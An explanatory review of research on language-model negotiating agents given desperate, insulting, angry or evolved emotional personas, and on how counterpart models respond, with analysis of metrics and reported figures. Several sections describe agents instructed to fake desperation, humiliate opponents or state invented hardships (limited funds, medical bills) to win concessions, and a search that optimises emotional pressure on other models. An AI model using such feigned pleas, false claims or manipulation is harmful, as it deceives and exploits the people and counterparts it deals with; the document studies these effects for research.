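# How language-model negotiators respond to aggressive, desperate and deferential counterpart personas

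## How an agent negotiates and what a persona changes

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which software makes and answers offers for people or firms. Much of the recent software runs on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For example, a car buyer might give one model a budget and instructions to get a low price, while the dealer gives another model the car's cost and instructions to get a high price. The two models then haggle in ordinary English until they agree or stop. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a test market of this kind from real consumer products because they expected that shoppers and merchants may soon both delegate their bargaining.

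The principal is the person or organisation with something to gain. The agent is the model that bargains for the principal, and the counterpart is the agent on the other side. Besides a price limit, a principal can give its agent a manner, such as begging, threatening, hurrying, flattering or deferring. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether this manner affects the counterpart. In some, models concede more to a desperate or aggressive agent, although one might expect a well-built counterpart to ignore a plea, which is easy to write and doesn't change what the principal stands to lose. In others, the manner has no effect, or it wins better prices but failed deals cancel out the gains. Some of these differences arise because the experiments measure different things.

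### One negotiation, step by step

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small price game that later experiments reuse. A seller's agent owns one object, X, and its instructions put the cost of X at 40 ZUP, an invented currency. A buyer's agent holds 100 ZUP, and its instructions set 60 ZUP as the most it will pay. Neither agent sees the other's instructions.

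The 40 and the 60 are reservation prices, the worst price each principal would accept. The gap between them, 20 ZUP, is the surplus. Any price inside the gap leaves both principals better off than no deal, and the price determines how they divide the surplus.

The seller moves first. On each turn, an agent writes labelled text that includes its reasoning, a message and a proposed trade. The program running the game shows the other agent the message and the trade but not the reasoning. The other agent can accept, which ends the game at that price, or make a counteroffer. An agent makes a concession when it moves from its previous offer towards the other side's. If ten rounds pass without an acceptance, the game ends in an impasse.

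The seller's gain is the price minus 40, and the buyer's gain is 60 minus the price:

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Deal at 45 | 5 | 15 |
| Deal at 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Deal at 55 | 15 | 5 |
| Impasse | 0 | 0 |

If *b* is the buyer's reservation price, *s* the seller's and *p* the agreed price, the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. These gains add up to *b* − *s*, so changing the price within the gap only moves ZUP from one side to the other, and only an impasse reduces the total. An impasse counts as zero because a principal is, by definition, indifferent between dealing at its reservation price and walking away.

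*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the same accounting but includes cases, as real markets do, where the buyer's limit is below the seller's. In these cases, a third of those in its tournament, any price would leave at least one side worse off than no deal, so an impasse is the right result. The agents don't know in advance which kind of case they are in and have to find out by bargaining.

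### What a persona is

A persona is a sentence or two that the experimenter or the principal adds to the agent's instructions. To make a desperate buyer, Bianchi and colleagues added: "You must fake being desperate. Supplicate and beg to spend less ZUP." They did not change the most the buyer would pay, which was 60 ZUP, the game's currency. The counterpart sees only the resulting messages and offers, not the added instructions.

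Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) print parts of one game between a pleading seller and a cutthroat buyer in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* The seller's persona included an instruction to beg "to lower the ZUP you have to spend", which makes sense only for a buyer, but the agent pleaded for a higher price anyway. It opened at 80, twice its cost, and explained in its private reasoning that a high start would leave room to come down and look generous. The buyer dismissed the emotional appeal as a tactic in its own private reasoning and countered with 40. Some turns later the buyer offered 48, which would already have given the seller a gain of 8, but the seller asked for 50 and called this its absolute lowest price. The buyer accepted, and each principal gained 10.

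By the end, the buyer took the seller's emotional state as a sign that 50 really was the seller's lowest price, when the true minimum was 40. But the buyer also noted that 50 was comfortable given its own limit of 60, so we can't tell from one transcript whether it would have refused a calm request for 50.

*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) uses longer personas. Each emotional agent gets a block headed "Tone and Persona", with the name of an emotion, a line on how to behave and an instruction to show the emotion throughout. Neutral agents get no such block. For anger, the line on behaviour is "Respond firmly; resist aggressive discount requests; reinforce value", which is advice about bargaining at least as much as about tone. But the emotion's name alone was enough to change what an agent did. When Luca and colleagues also ran the experiment with only the name, the share of negotiations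 that ended in a deal changed little. Happy buyers reached a deal with neutral sellers 33% of the time with the extra line and 37% without it, and angry buyers stayed below 2% against every type of seller in both versions.

### Style, offers and stakes

A message in a negotiation mixes things that an experiment has to keep apart. Suppose the seller whose cost is 40 now asks for 48. It could write any of these:

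| Manner | Message |
|---|---|
| Cool | "My price is 48." |
| Angry | "I've had enough of this. 48, and stop wasting my time." |
| Pleading | "Please, I can't get by on less. Could you manage 48?" |
| Grateful | "You've been so patient with me, thank you. Would 48 suit you?" |

The offer is 48 in every row, and if the buyer accepts, the seller gains 8 and the buyer 12. The stakes are also the same in every row. They are what the principal stands to gain or lose, and they depend on its reservation price, its alternatives and what it loses from delay. Only the style varies, meaning the tone, emotion and politeness of the message apart from the offer in it.

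The stakes, the style and the offer can each change independently. If the seller's cost were 46, it could send the same pleading message word for word, but it would gain only 2 ZUP and have much better reason to plead. Or the seller could keep its cost of 40 and its pleading tone and ask for 52, which changes the offer. A buyer that cares only about its own principal's gain should treat the four messages alike, unless the style carries some information about the stakes.

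When agents negotiate in free conversation, it can be hard to separate their offers from their style of speaking. For example, "I might manage something around 48" may or may not be a proposal. Zhu and colleagues used a separate model to extract the current price from the seller's messages and judge whether the buyer had agreed. Bergemann and colleagues gave their agents one command for making a binding offer and another for sending a message, so the offers were recorded exactly, however the messages were worded.

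### Two routes to a different price

If sellers with plain instructions settle at an average of 50 ZUP and pleading sellers at an average of 53, the extra 3 ZUP could arise in two ways.

A persona can change the result of a negotiation by changing the agent's own decisions. An agent with a pleading persona may open at 80 where the plain agent would open at 65, concede more slowly, or reject a final offer that the plain agent would accept. Even a counterpart that doesn't respond to tone could then end up paying more, because it faces different offers. A persona can also change how the counterpart responds. In this case, the agent makes the same offers as the plain agent, but the counterpart concedes more because of the wording. Only this second effect is susceptibility, which is a change in an agent's concessions or results caused by its counterpart's style while the stakes stay the same.

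If the 3 ZUP come from the agent's own offers, the principal could get them without begging by telling the agent to open higher, and the other side would gain nothing from using a model that ignores tone. If they come from the counterpart's reaction to the begging, the weakness is in the counterpart, which is responding to tone.

Luca and colleagues take this distinction from psychologists, who apply it to human negotiators. In their experiment, the angry persona seems to have mostly affected the buyers who were given it. Angry buyers rejected 87% of negotiations outright and accepted 0.4%, while neutral buyers rejected 57% and accepted 15%. Only the buyer could accept or reject in this set-up, so the seller could not have ended the talks.

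When both agents are live, the two routes are usually hard to separate, because the counterpart's reply to the first message shapes the persona agent's next offer. The routes can also cancel out. An agent in a desperate role might settle for less than it should while its pleas draw extra concessions from the counterpart. The average price would then stay at 50, and an experimenter who looked only at prices would report no effect even though the counterpart was susceptible to the pleas.

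Researchers can avoid this by fixing one side's offers in advance, so that its emotion can affect the outcome only through the other side's response. Van Dijk, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) describe earlier experiments in which people negotiated with a simulated opponent that made preprogrammed counteroffers over six rounds and sent angry or happy reactions. *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004) reports that people conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one. Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead found in *Supplication and Appeasement in Conflict and Negotiation* that people also conceded more to a disappointed or worried opponent than to an unemotional one.

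*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar instrument for language models. A program chooses the counterpart's price, then its mood and posture, and a language model only puts the result into words. All 13 models tested captured less of the surplus when the messages conveyed mood and posture than when the program muted these cues. The loss ranged from about 1 to 6 percentage points, and for four models it was small enough to be due to chance.

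### Four ways to score a persona

Experimenters report a persona's effects in at least four ways. The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. The win rate is the share in which an agent gets more than half of the surplus, which for a seller in the 40/60 game means a price above 50. The average price is calculated only from completed deals. The average gain is calculated from all negotiations, counting each impasse as zero.

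These measures can rank the same personas in different orders. In an invented example, a seller with a cost of 40 runs 100 negotiations under each of three sets of instructions, against buyers with a limit of 60. With plain instructions, it closes 38 deals at a price of 53 and 57 at 49, and 5 negotiations fail. When it pleads, it closes 70 deals at 51 and 30 at 44. When it threatens, it closes 60 deals at 56, and the other 40 negotiations fail.

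| Instructions | Deal rate | Win rate (impasses left out) | Price among completed deals | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 40% | 50.6 | 10.1 |
| Pleading | 100% | 70% | 48.9 | 8.9 |
| Threatening | 60% | 100% | 56.0 | 9.6 |

The agent told to plead has the highest deal rate but the lowest average gain. The agent told to threaten wins every deal it completes and gets the best price, yet it gains less overall than an agent with plain instructions. The win rate treats a deal at 51 and a deal at 59 as equal, and the price among completed deals leaves out the negotiations that the persona caused to fail. The average gain is the deal rate multiplied by the average gain in completed deals (for threats, 0.60 × 16 = 9.6). Zhang and colleagues split it this way to see whether a model is bad at reaching deals or at gaining from them. For a principal that bargains often, the average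 gain is the figure that matters. A principal that badly needs one particular deal should reflect that need in its reservation price.

Average price and win rate also diverge in real results. The desperate sellers of Jeon and colleagues sold at an average of 47.50 ZUP, almost the same as the 47.54 of sellers with no persona, but won 44% of their games against 33%, so their wins must have been narrower or their losses larger. The same games therefore suggest that desperation helps sellers if success is measured by win rate, and that it makes almost no difference if success is measured by average price. Win rates from different papers aren't always comparable either. Jeon and colleagues divide wins by all games, whereas Bianchi and colleagues exclude ties, which makes risky personas look better. In Bianchi and colleagues' game about splitting 100 dollars, the insulting agent won 82% of the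 games that had a winner but earned about the same on average as an agent with no persona, because it got nothing in so many of its games.

Among the buyers of Luca and colleagues, the fearful ones got the largest discount, 17% off the retail price against 10% for happy buyers. But they closed 3.5% of their negotiations and the happy buyers 29%. Spread over all negotiations, that comes to a discount of roughly 0.6% for fear and 2.9% for happiness, which reverses the order. (The deal rates look so low partly because half of the negotiations gave the buyer a budget below the seller's cost, where no deal was the correct outcome.)

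The deal rate is becoming less informative with newer models. Twelve of the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested closed at least 93% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both closed more than 99%, but Doubao captured 52% of the surplus and Claude captured 69%. With models like these, a persona could change the price substantially while barely changing the deal rate.

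## Experiments with desperate and insulting personas

The claim that an agent can profit by pretending to be desperate goes back to Bianchi and colleagues, who reported that the tactic raised an agent's payoff by 20% when copies of GPT-4 bargained with one another. In a larger experiment from November 2025, desperate buyers gained about 50% more than buyers with no particular character, but desperate sellers got no better price. In both experiments, the persona could change what an agent asked for as well as how it asked.

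### GPT-4 against a begging or insulting copy of itself

In Bianchi and colleagues' persona experiment, both players were GPT-4. The first player always had plain instructions, and the second had either plain instructions or one of two personas, so any difference in the results had to start with the second player. Each version of the second player played each of three games 80 times.

One persona prompt told the agent to fake desperation and beg, with slightly different wording for each game. The other, which the researchers called "cunning", told the agent to be sly and added: "Humiliate your opponent as much as possible. Insult them."

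One game was the price game with a cost of 40 ZUP and a limit of 60, with the second player as the buyer. Another was a version of the ultimatum game in which the first player holds 100 dollars and the two players have eight rounds to agree on a split. If they fail, both get nothing. In the exchange game, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y. Each tries to end up with more units in total, so a one-for-one swap benefits neither.

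The personas made the most striking difference in the ultimatum game. The second player often got more than 50 dollars with either persona, but almost never with plain instructions. Bianchi and colleagues print part of one game in which the first player offered an even split. The cunning agent called the offer "barely an improvement", mocked the other player's negotiating skills, demanded at least 70 dollars and eventually got 65. When the plain agent was offered an even split, it reasoned privately that this was very generous and that it should accept.

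### Why the insulting agent won 82% of its games and gained nothing

The cunning agent won 82% of the ultimatum games that had a winner, but it earned about as much on average as the plain agent, around $49. Games without a deal lower its average but not its win rate, because they count as ties, which the win rate excludes.

Bianchi and colleagues don't report how many games failed, but a rough calculation suggests about 19% of the cunning agent's games. Suppose the agent took 65 dollars whenever it won and 40 whenever it lost. With 82% wins, it would average 60.50 dollars per deal, and about 19% of its games would have to fail for its overall average to drop to 49. On these assumptions, the insults would have gained the agent's own principal nothing, while the first player's average would have fallen from about 50 dollars to about 32.

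The plain agent's win rate is also hard to interpret. The agent never gets more than 50 dollars but averages about 49, so it must split the money evenly in most of its games. Even splits also count as ties, which the win rate leaves out, so its win rate of about zero is based only on the few games in which it got less than half. The games left out were mostly worth 50 dollars to the plain agent, but for the cunning agent they also included games worth nothing.

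### Where the 20% comes from

Bianchi and colleagues give the 20% figure in their abstract, where they compare the desperate agent's payoff with that of an agent without a persona against standard GPT-4. They never name the game, and their bar charts of the persona results have no printed values. Their other results make one of the three games much more likely than the others. In the table, the ultimatum figure comes from the persona experiment. The other two come from GPT-4's games as second player in the main tournament, which had no personas and set different models against each other:

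| Game | Average gain of a plain second player | The same plus 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | about 49 dollars | about 59 dollars |
| Price | about 19 ZUP | about 23 ZUP |
| Exchange | 0.57 to 1.38 units | 0.68 to 1.66 units |

In the price game, the plain GPT-4 buyer already paid only about 41 ZUP on average across different seller models. To gain another 20%, it would have had to pay about 37, which is below the seller's cost. In the exchange game, GPT-4's average gain depended on which model played first, and the margins of error were between 0.5 and 0.8 units. A 20% rise would be at most about 0.3 units, which would be hard to tell from chance. A 20% gain would be both possible and noticeable only in the ultimatum game, so the figure probably means that begging raised the agent's share in that game from about 49 dollars to about 59.

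Bianchi and colleagues also write that both personas raised the win rate and the average payoff in every game. This can't be quite right, because the plain buyer had already won every price game, so its win rate could not rise, and the cunning agent's average in the ultimatum game was almost unchanged. The experiment shows that a short instruction to beg or insult could get GPT-4 more than half of the money in a game where it otherwise settled for half. It is much weaker evidence about haggling over a price, where the plain buyer already got nearly everything.

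### Seven personas and six models

Jeon and colleagues tested only the price game, but with more personas and with six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. The buyer and the seller each got one of seven personas: competitive, cunning, selfish, desperate, cooperative, altruistic, or a control with no particular character. Six models and seven personas on each side make 1,764 combinations, and the researchers ran 1,737 rounds, so they seem to have played most combinations once.

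The seller's cost was again 40 ZUP and the buyer's limit was 60, so the buyer won if the price was below 50 and the seller won if it was above. The table gives the results by persona. Lower prices are better for buyers and higher prices are better for sellers.

| Persona | Buyer's win rate | Buyer's average price | Seller's win rate | Seller's average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 48% | 50.99 | 33% | 47.54 |
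| Desperate | 61% | 46.74 | 44% | 47.50 |
| Competitive | 63% | 46.38 | 65% | 55.96 |
| Cunning | 62% | 47.04 | 64% | 55.08 |
| Selfish | 55% | 49.04 | 51% | 51.57 |
| Cooperative | 42% | 52.39 | 16% | 43.88 |
| Altruistic | 44% | 52.33 | 15% | 43.63 |

For buyers, begging worked about as well as aggression. Desperate buyers paid 4.25 ZUP less than control buyers, about a fifth of the 20 ZUP surplus, and competitive buyers paid 4.61 ZUP less. Cooperative and altruistic buyers each paid a little over 1 ZUP more than control buyers.

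Sellers gained more than buyers from aggressive personas and lost more from kind ones. Competitive sellers got 8.42 ZUP more than control sellers and cunning sellers got 7.54 more, while cooperative and altruistic sellers got almost 4 less. The seller's persona may have mattered more because the seller makes the first offer in this game, so a competitive seller can start with a high price.

Desperate sellers won more often than control sellers but got no better average price. Across the whole experiment, the average price was 59.53 when the seller won and 41.35 when the buyer won, so the winner usually took almost everything. At those prices, the desperate sellers' win rate would have given them an average of about 49.75, over 2 ZUP more than they got. Part of the shortfall may come from the mistake in the desperate seller's prompt, an instruction to beg for a lower price.

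Jeon and colleagues report no significance tests. A rough calculation from their counts gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for the difference between two personas' win rates, so the desperate buyers' 13-point advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. The desperate sellers' 10-point advantage only just exceeds the margin, and with so many personas to compare, one or two differences of that size could occur by chance.

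The choice of model mattered more than the persona. Average selling prices ran from 40.07 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 55.05 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a wider gap than the one between altruistic and competitive sellers. GPT-4-Turbo, a close relative of the GPT-4 version that Bianchi and colleagues used, won only 8% of its rounds as a seller, which fits their finding that GPT-4 gave buyers nearly the whole surplus. Gemini 1.5 Flash won 5%, and its average price in the rounds it lost must have been below 39. That is under its cost, so its principal would have been better off with no deal. A buyer has little to gain from begging when the seller gives in this easily to everyone, so an average over all six models may understate how much begging affects a firmer seller.

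### How draws and failed deals enter the averages

Jeon and colleagues count a round as a draw if the price was exactly 50 ZUP or the agents reached no deal. They write that they recorded prices only for completed deals, but their totals list all 96 draws at exactly 50 ZUP, and the averages for the personas match those totals only if the draws count as 50. They don't report how many draws were failed negotiations. Each failure recorded at 50 would credit both principals with a gain of 10 ZUP that neither received.

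In this case the problem is small, because only 5.5% of the rounds were draws. The average gains can be worked out both ways:

| Persona and role | Average gain if every draw was a deal at 50 | Average gain if every draw was an impasse |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate buyer | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| Control buyer | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| Desperate seller | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Control seller | 7.5 | 6.7 |

The desperate buyers' advantage is between 4.2 and 4.7 ZUP, however the draws are counted. The desperate sellers' advantage is between 0 and 0.3 ZUP.

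By the same counts, aggression led to few failures here. Competitive and cunning agents drew between 2% and 5% of their rounds, and control agents 8% or 9%. Even if all the aggressive agents' draws were impasses, they failed far less often than Bianchi and colleagues' insulting agent, which failed roughly 19% of the time. This may be because "cunning" meant different things in the two studies. Jeon and colleagues' description mentions exaggerating and misleading but not insults. The games also differ. A demand for 70 of the 100 dollars openly leaves the other side with the smaller part, but a buyer in the price game can't see how much a seller gains.

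### Whether the words or the offers did it

The personas also changed what their own agents asked for, so neither experiment can show how much of a persona's effect came from the counterpart's reaction to its style. In the ultimatum example, the plain agent took the 50 dollars, while the cunning agent demanded 70 and got 65. Bianchi and colleagues did not test a polite agent that asked for 70, which might also have got 65.

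The price game of Bianchi and colleagues has the same problem. In one message they print, a cunning buyer called the object a "shiny pebble" and opened at 10 ZUP, 30 below the seller's cost. A desperate buyer reasoned privately that too low an offer might offend the seller, then begged for a price of 45 ZUP. The two messages differ in the offer at least as much as in the tone.

Low offers probably worked on GPT-4 regardless of their wording. In a separate test without personas, Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to split the difference, with each new offer close to the average of the last two. If a seller asks for 60, the midpoint is 52.50 when the buyer offers 45 but only 35 when the buyer offers 10. A seller that splits the difference will therefore come down much further for the lower offer, even if it ignores the insult.

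Another of their tests suggests that high demands alone could also explain the cunning agent's failed games. The researchers set the second player's proposal in a three-turn ultimatum game, offering plain GPT-4 every amount from 0 to 10 units out of 10, with 20 trials for each. The smaller the offer, the less often GPT-4 accepted, although refusing left it with nothing. So an agent that demands 70 of 100 dollars should meet some refusals even when it is courteous. Neither experiment varied the tone while holding the amounts fixed, which would have separated the effect of tone from that of the size of the demand.

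The software would have allowed it. It saves each game in a form that researchers can reload, edit and run again, so Bianchi and colleagues could have taken a begging message, kept the offer, removed the begging and compared the replies. They report no such run. (Zhang and colleagues, among others, have since fixed the offers in advance.)

Jeon and colleagues defined some personas partly by how they bargain. Their competitive persona makes an extreme first offer, and their altruistic one is willing to sacrifice its own gains, so an altruistic seller that ends up with a low price may simply be following its instructions. The selfish persona is supposed to be logical and systematic, with little interest in emotional appeals. Selfish sellers still got about 4 ZUP more than control sellers, nearly half of the competitive sellers' advantage. This suggests that holding out for more accounts for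 a good part of what aggressive sellers gained. Among buyers, however, begging saved 4.25 ZUP and selfishness only 1.95. A real reaction to the pleas is therefore more plausible for buyers, although the desperate buyers may also have made lower offers.

The effect of a begging tone is also hard to isolate, because begging usually comes with factual claims. The desperate buyer in Bianchi and colleagues' example falsely wrote that its "funds are so limited". A seller that treated this claim as true would have had a reason to accept less, and its concession would then be a response to the buyer's stated limit rather than to the pleading tone.

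Jeon and colleagues gave personas to sellers as well as buyers, which also complicates the result. The comparison between desperate and control buyers is still fair, since both met roughly the same mix of sellers. But six out of every seven sellers had a persona, and some were instructed to be generous. The 4.25 ZUP is therefore an average over many different seller personas, and a firm that gives its seller no persona might lose more or less than that to a begging buyer. The researchers also chart the results for each pair of personas. Prices were highest when competitive or cunning sellers met cooperative or altruistic buyers. But each pair played only about 35 rounds, spread over six models on each side, which is too few to measure how one model with plain instructions responds to begging.

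Jeon and colleagues also estimated how strongly each model's results depended on personas. They trained a statistical model to predict the final price from the two agents' language models and personas, then calculated how much each persona contributed to the prediction. By this measure, personas mattered most for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and least for GPT-4-Turbo. A high score means that a model bargained very differently when it was assigned a persona. The score does not measure how easily the model gives way to a counterpart's persona.

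### No repetition on newer models

All of these models are old. *Mimicking Human Emotions*, a 2024 workshop paper that used the same seven personas in the same price game, tested only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, a GPT-4 preview and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either persona experiment on models from 2026.

The closest study, *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), reran the three games without personas, using six models available in late 2025, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. Its results give two reasons not to assume that the old persona effects are the same in newer models.

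Newer models divide the surplus differently even without a persona. GPT-4 buyers with no persona left sellers with about 1 ZUP of the 20 ZUP surplus. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played against themselves, the seller did better than the buyer at that surplus, and buyers pulled ahead only once the surplus reached about 50 ZUP for Claude and 65 for Gemini. A begging buyer would now have more to gain than it had against GPT-4, but it would also face a seller that concedes less. Newer models can also take a large share in the ultimatum game without a persona. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.35 of the 100 dollars when it made the first offer to GPT-4.1 mini, far more than the roughly 59 that begging probably got for GPT-4.

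First offers still predict final prices. Ríos and colleagues found a correlation between the two of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bianchi and colleagues had found 0.72 for GPT-4, but they used raw prices, so part of that correlation may arise because sellers with higher costs both open and finish higher. Ríos and colleagues measured prices as a share of the surplus, which at least partly adjusts for differences in cost. If opening offers have this much influence, a persona that makes an agent open more aggressively could still change the price against a newer model that ignores the persona's tone.

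## Anger and other emotional pressure, fixed and learned

An agent that applies pressure usually gets a better price when it reaches a deal, but it reaches fewer deals. Suppose two agents are dividing $100, and an agent with plain instructions averages $50. If an aggressive agent gets $65 when there is a deal and nothing when there isn't, it averages more than $50 only if fewer than about 23% of its negotiations fail (65 × 0.77 ≈ 50).

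Pressure raises an agent's average gain if the failure rate stays below 1 − *g*/*h*, where *g* is the plain agent's average gain over all its negotiations and *h* is the aggressive agent's average gain per completed deal. If *g* is 50, an aggressive agent that gains 55 per deal breaks even at a failure rate of 9%, and one that gains 80 breaks even at 37.5%. The gains have to be measured from the reservation price. If a seller with a cost of 40 ZUP sells at 55 instead of 50, the price rises by a tenth but the gain rises by half, so the seller breaks even at a failure rate of 33%. The counterpart is worse off whether or not the pressure helps the aggressive agent. At the break-even point in the 100-dollar example, the counterpart's average gain falls from 50 dollars to about 27.

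### Buyers with one fixed emotion

Most of the emotions Luca and colleagues tested fall short of break-even. They assigned the buyer and the seller one of six emotional states each, making 36 pairs. Each pair negotiated over 350 consumer products, with two buyer budgets and three repetitions, for a total of 378,000 negotiations across five models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model bargained against a copy of itself.

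| Buyer's emotion | Deal rate | Deal rate with only the emotion's name | Discount off retail in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.39% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 3.6% | 17.4% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 11.7% | 8.0% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 15.2% | 8.6% |
| Happiness | 28.91% | 28.9% | 10.1% |

No proper deal was possible in half of the runs, so these rates have a ceiling of 50%. In the other half, the buyer could pay 20% more than the retail price. Happy buyers therefore closed at most about 58% of the possible deals, neutral buyers 31% and angry buyers less than 1%. Even the neutral figure is low for a buyer that could afford the full retail price, and it is far below the rates that Zhang and colleagues found for most newer models.

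Impossible deals don't fully explain the angry buyers' 87% rejection rate. Even if the buyers rejected every impossible deal, they must also have rejected at least 74% of the possible ones.

Some of these rejections may be measurement errors. The buyer had no command for walking away, so GPT-4o-mini labelled each of the buyer's replies as an acceptance, a rejection or a continuation, and a rejection label ended the talks. It could have mislabelled a furious counteroffer as a rejection. When the buyer was angry, human annotators agreed with the labels between 76% and 84% of the time, depending on the model.

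Fearful buyers got the largest discounts but closed too few deals to come out ahead of neutral buyers. Measured from the buyer's limit of 20% above retail, a neutral buyer gained 28.6% of the retail price per deal and a fearful one gained 37.4%. To match the neutral buyers' total gain, fearful buyers needed to close at least 76% as many deals, but they closed 23% as many.

Anger also left sellers worse off overall. Angry sellers earned an average markup of 17.8% over cost, against 12.8% for neutral sellers, so they needed about 72% as many deals to break even with neutral sellers, but they closed only about 48% as many. Sellers couldn't end the talks themselves, so the lost deals depended on how buyers responded. Buyers may have been responding to the higher prices as much as to the angry wording.

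### Whether the instructions ordered firmness

The instructions for other emotions also included bargaining advice. Fearful negotiators were told to avoid risky concessions, and sad ones to show "moderate flexibility". Luca and colleagues list one line of instructions for each emotion, with no separate versions for buyers and sellers. Several lines fit only a seller, because a buyer has no margins to protect and no reason to resist requests for a discount.

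These lines don't explain the differences in deal rates, which barely changed when only the emotion's name remained. When both agents were neutral, they had the same instructions in both versions, yet the deal rate was 16.4% in one and 18.7% in the other, which gives a rough measure of how much results vary between runs. No average in the table differs by more than those 2.3 percentage points.

However, Luca and colleagues published only deal rates for the shorter version, so the fearful buyers' large discounts could still come from the instruction to avoid risky concessions.

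### Whether sellers conceded more to angry buyers

Luca and colleagues also report that angry buyers drew the steepest concessions from sellers, almost three times as steep as those that happy buyers drew. They measure steepness as the average price cut per round:

(starting price − last price) ÷ number of rounds

A short negotiation can score high on this measure even if the seller doesn't come down very far. Negotiations with angry buyers lasted 6 turns on average and those with happy buyers almost 14. Multiplying each model's average slope by its average length gives a rough figure for the total price cut:

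| Model | Slope with angry buyers ÷ slope with happy buyers | Turns with angry and happy buyers | Total cut for angry buyers ÷ total cut for happy buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.2 | 7.5 and 13.9 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.1 | 4.1 and 11.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3 | 3.3 and 10.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.6 | 5.3 and 14.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 10.2 and 17.5 | 1.7 |

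In four of the five models, sellers lowered their prices by about the same total amount whether or not the buyer was angry, but they did so in fewer turns when the buyer was angry. Anger may have sped up the concessions. But sellers may also make their biggest cuts early with any buyer, in which case prices would fall steeply in every short negotiation. Comparing prices after the same number of turns would separate these explanations, but Luca and colleagues don't report that comparison.

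Expensive houses also dominate the measure, and a seller's behaviour over groceries hardly affects it. The products cost between $6 and $12.5 million, and the published slopes for each model imply that the researchers divided every average by the same figure, about $1.5 million, instead of dividing each slope by its own product's price.

Angry buyers closed few deals, and the average discount in those deals was zero. The sellers' concessions therefore came in negotiations that failed.

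### EvoEmo: searching for a sequence of emotions

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) let a buyer agent change its emotion on every turn and used an evolutionary search to find changes that lowered the price.

A strategy in EvoEmo is mainly a table of probabilities for seven emotions. Each row is the buyer's current emotion and each column is the next one, so a cell might give a sad buyer a 30% chance of turning angry. The buyer starts out neutral. On each turn, the program draws the next emotion from the table and adds a line such as "You feel angry" to the buyer's instructions. The strategy also includes two settings for how random the buyer's text is and how quickly the randomness fades. The search works as follows:

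1. The program creates 20 random strategies and has a buyer negotiate with each.
2. It scores each strategy by the buyer's savings and the length of the talks. A failed negotiation scores zero.
3. It keeps the best quarter of the strategies and picks parents for the rest, favouring high scores.
4. It recombines the parents. Each strategy carries a set of emotion sequences, and the program can cut two of them at a random point and join the start of one to the end of the other.
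5. It mutates some of the new sequences by replacing an emotion with a random one.
6. It counts how often each emotion follows each other emotion in the new sequences, and moves the probability table 30% of the way towards those counts.
7. It repeats the process for up to five generations.

A completed deal scores *b* ÷ (1 + ln *e*), apart from a constant, where *b* is the saving as a share of the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost, and *e* is the number of rounds. One test item was a chandelier listed at 120 dollars that cost the seller 45.47. A buyer that pays 100 dollars saves 20, or 27% of the gap. The score is about 0.10 if the deal takes 5 rounds and 0.08 if it takes 10.

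Long and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 as both buyers and sellers, in all nine pairings. The agents bargained over 20 listings from CraigslistBargain, a standard set of cases for negotiation research. For comparison, they also ran buyers with no emotion and buyers with one fixed emotion.

Buyers with evolved strategies saved more than buyers with a fixed emotion or no emotion, and they reached a deal almost every time. Angry, sad and disgusted buyers often saved more than buyers with no emotion but reached a deal less often. Happy and surprised buyers saved less than those with no emotion. Gemini sellers defended their prices best against buyers with a fixed emotion or none, but they still made concessions to buyers with evolved strategies.

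The savings for each pairing appear only in a bar chart. A separate test gives figures for the progress of the search:

| Generations | Buyer's savings | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 90% |
| 3 | 35.4% | 99% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 100% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 100% |

Savings more than tripled while failures fell to zero, so if these numbers hold up, learned pressure avoids the usual trade-off between the two. The scoring rule encourages this, since a strategy that often ends in an impasse is unlikely to be kept.

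It is harder to tell what the search learned, because Long and colleagues did not compare the evolved strategies with random sequences of emotions, a limitation they acknowledge. A buyer that changes its emotion at random might get some of the same benefit.

The buyers' offers also varied with their emotions. In one printed negotiation over the chandelier, a tearful buyer opens at 60 dollars and pays 100. In another, a more matter-of-fact buyer opens at 104 and pays 108. The lower opening offer alone could explain the lower price. The instructions also made late concessions likely, because they told both agents to consider accepting or meeting halfway once their prices were within 10 dollars of each other.

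Like the begging messages in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, the pleas included invented facts. One buyer, bargaining over a car listed at 3,000 dollars, offered 2,000 and called it "literally all I have left after my medical bills". The seller expressed sympathy and came down to 2,600, then to 2,500. The buyer later offered 2,300 and 2,400, which should have raised some doubts about the claim that 2,000 was all it had.

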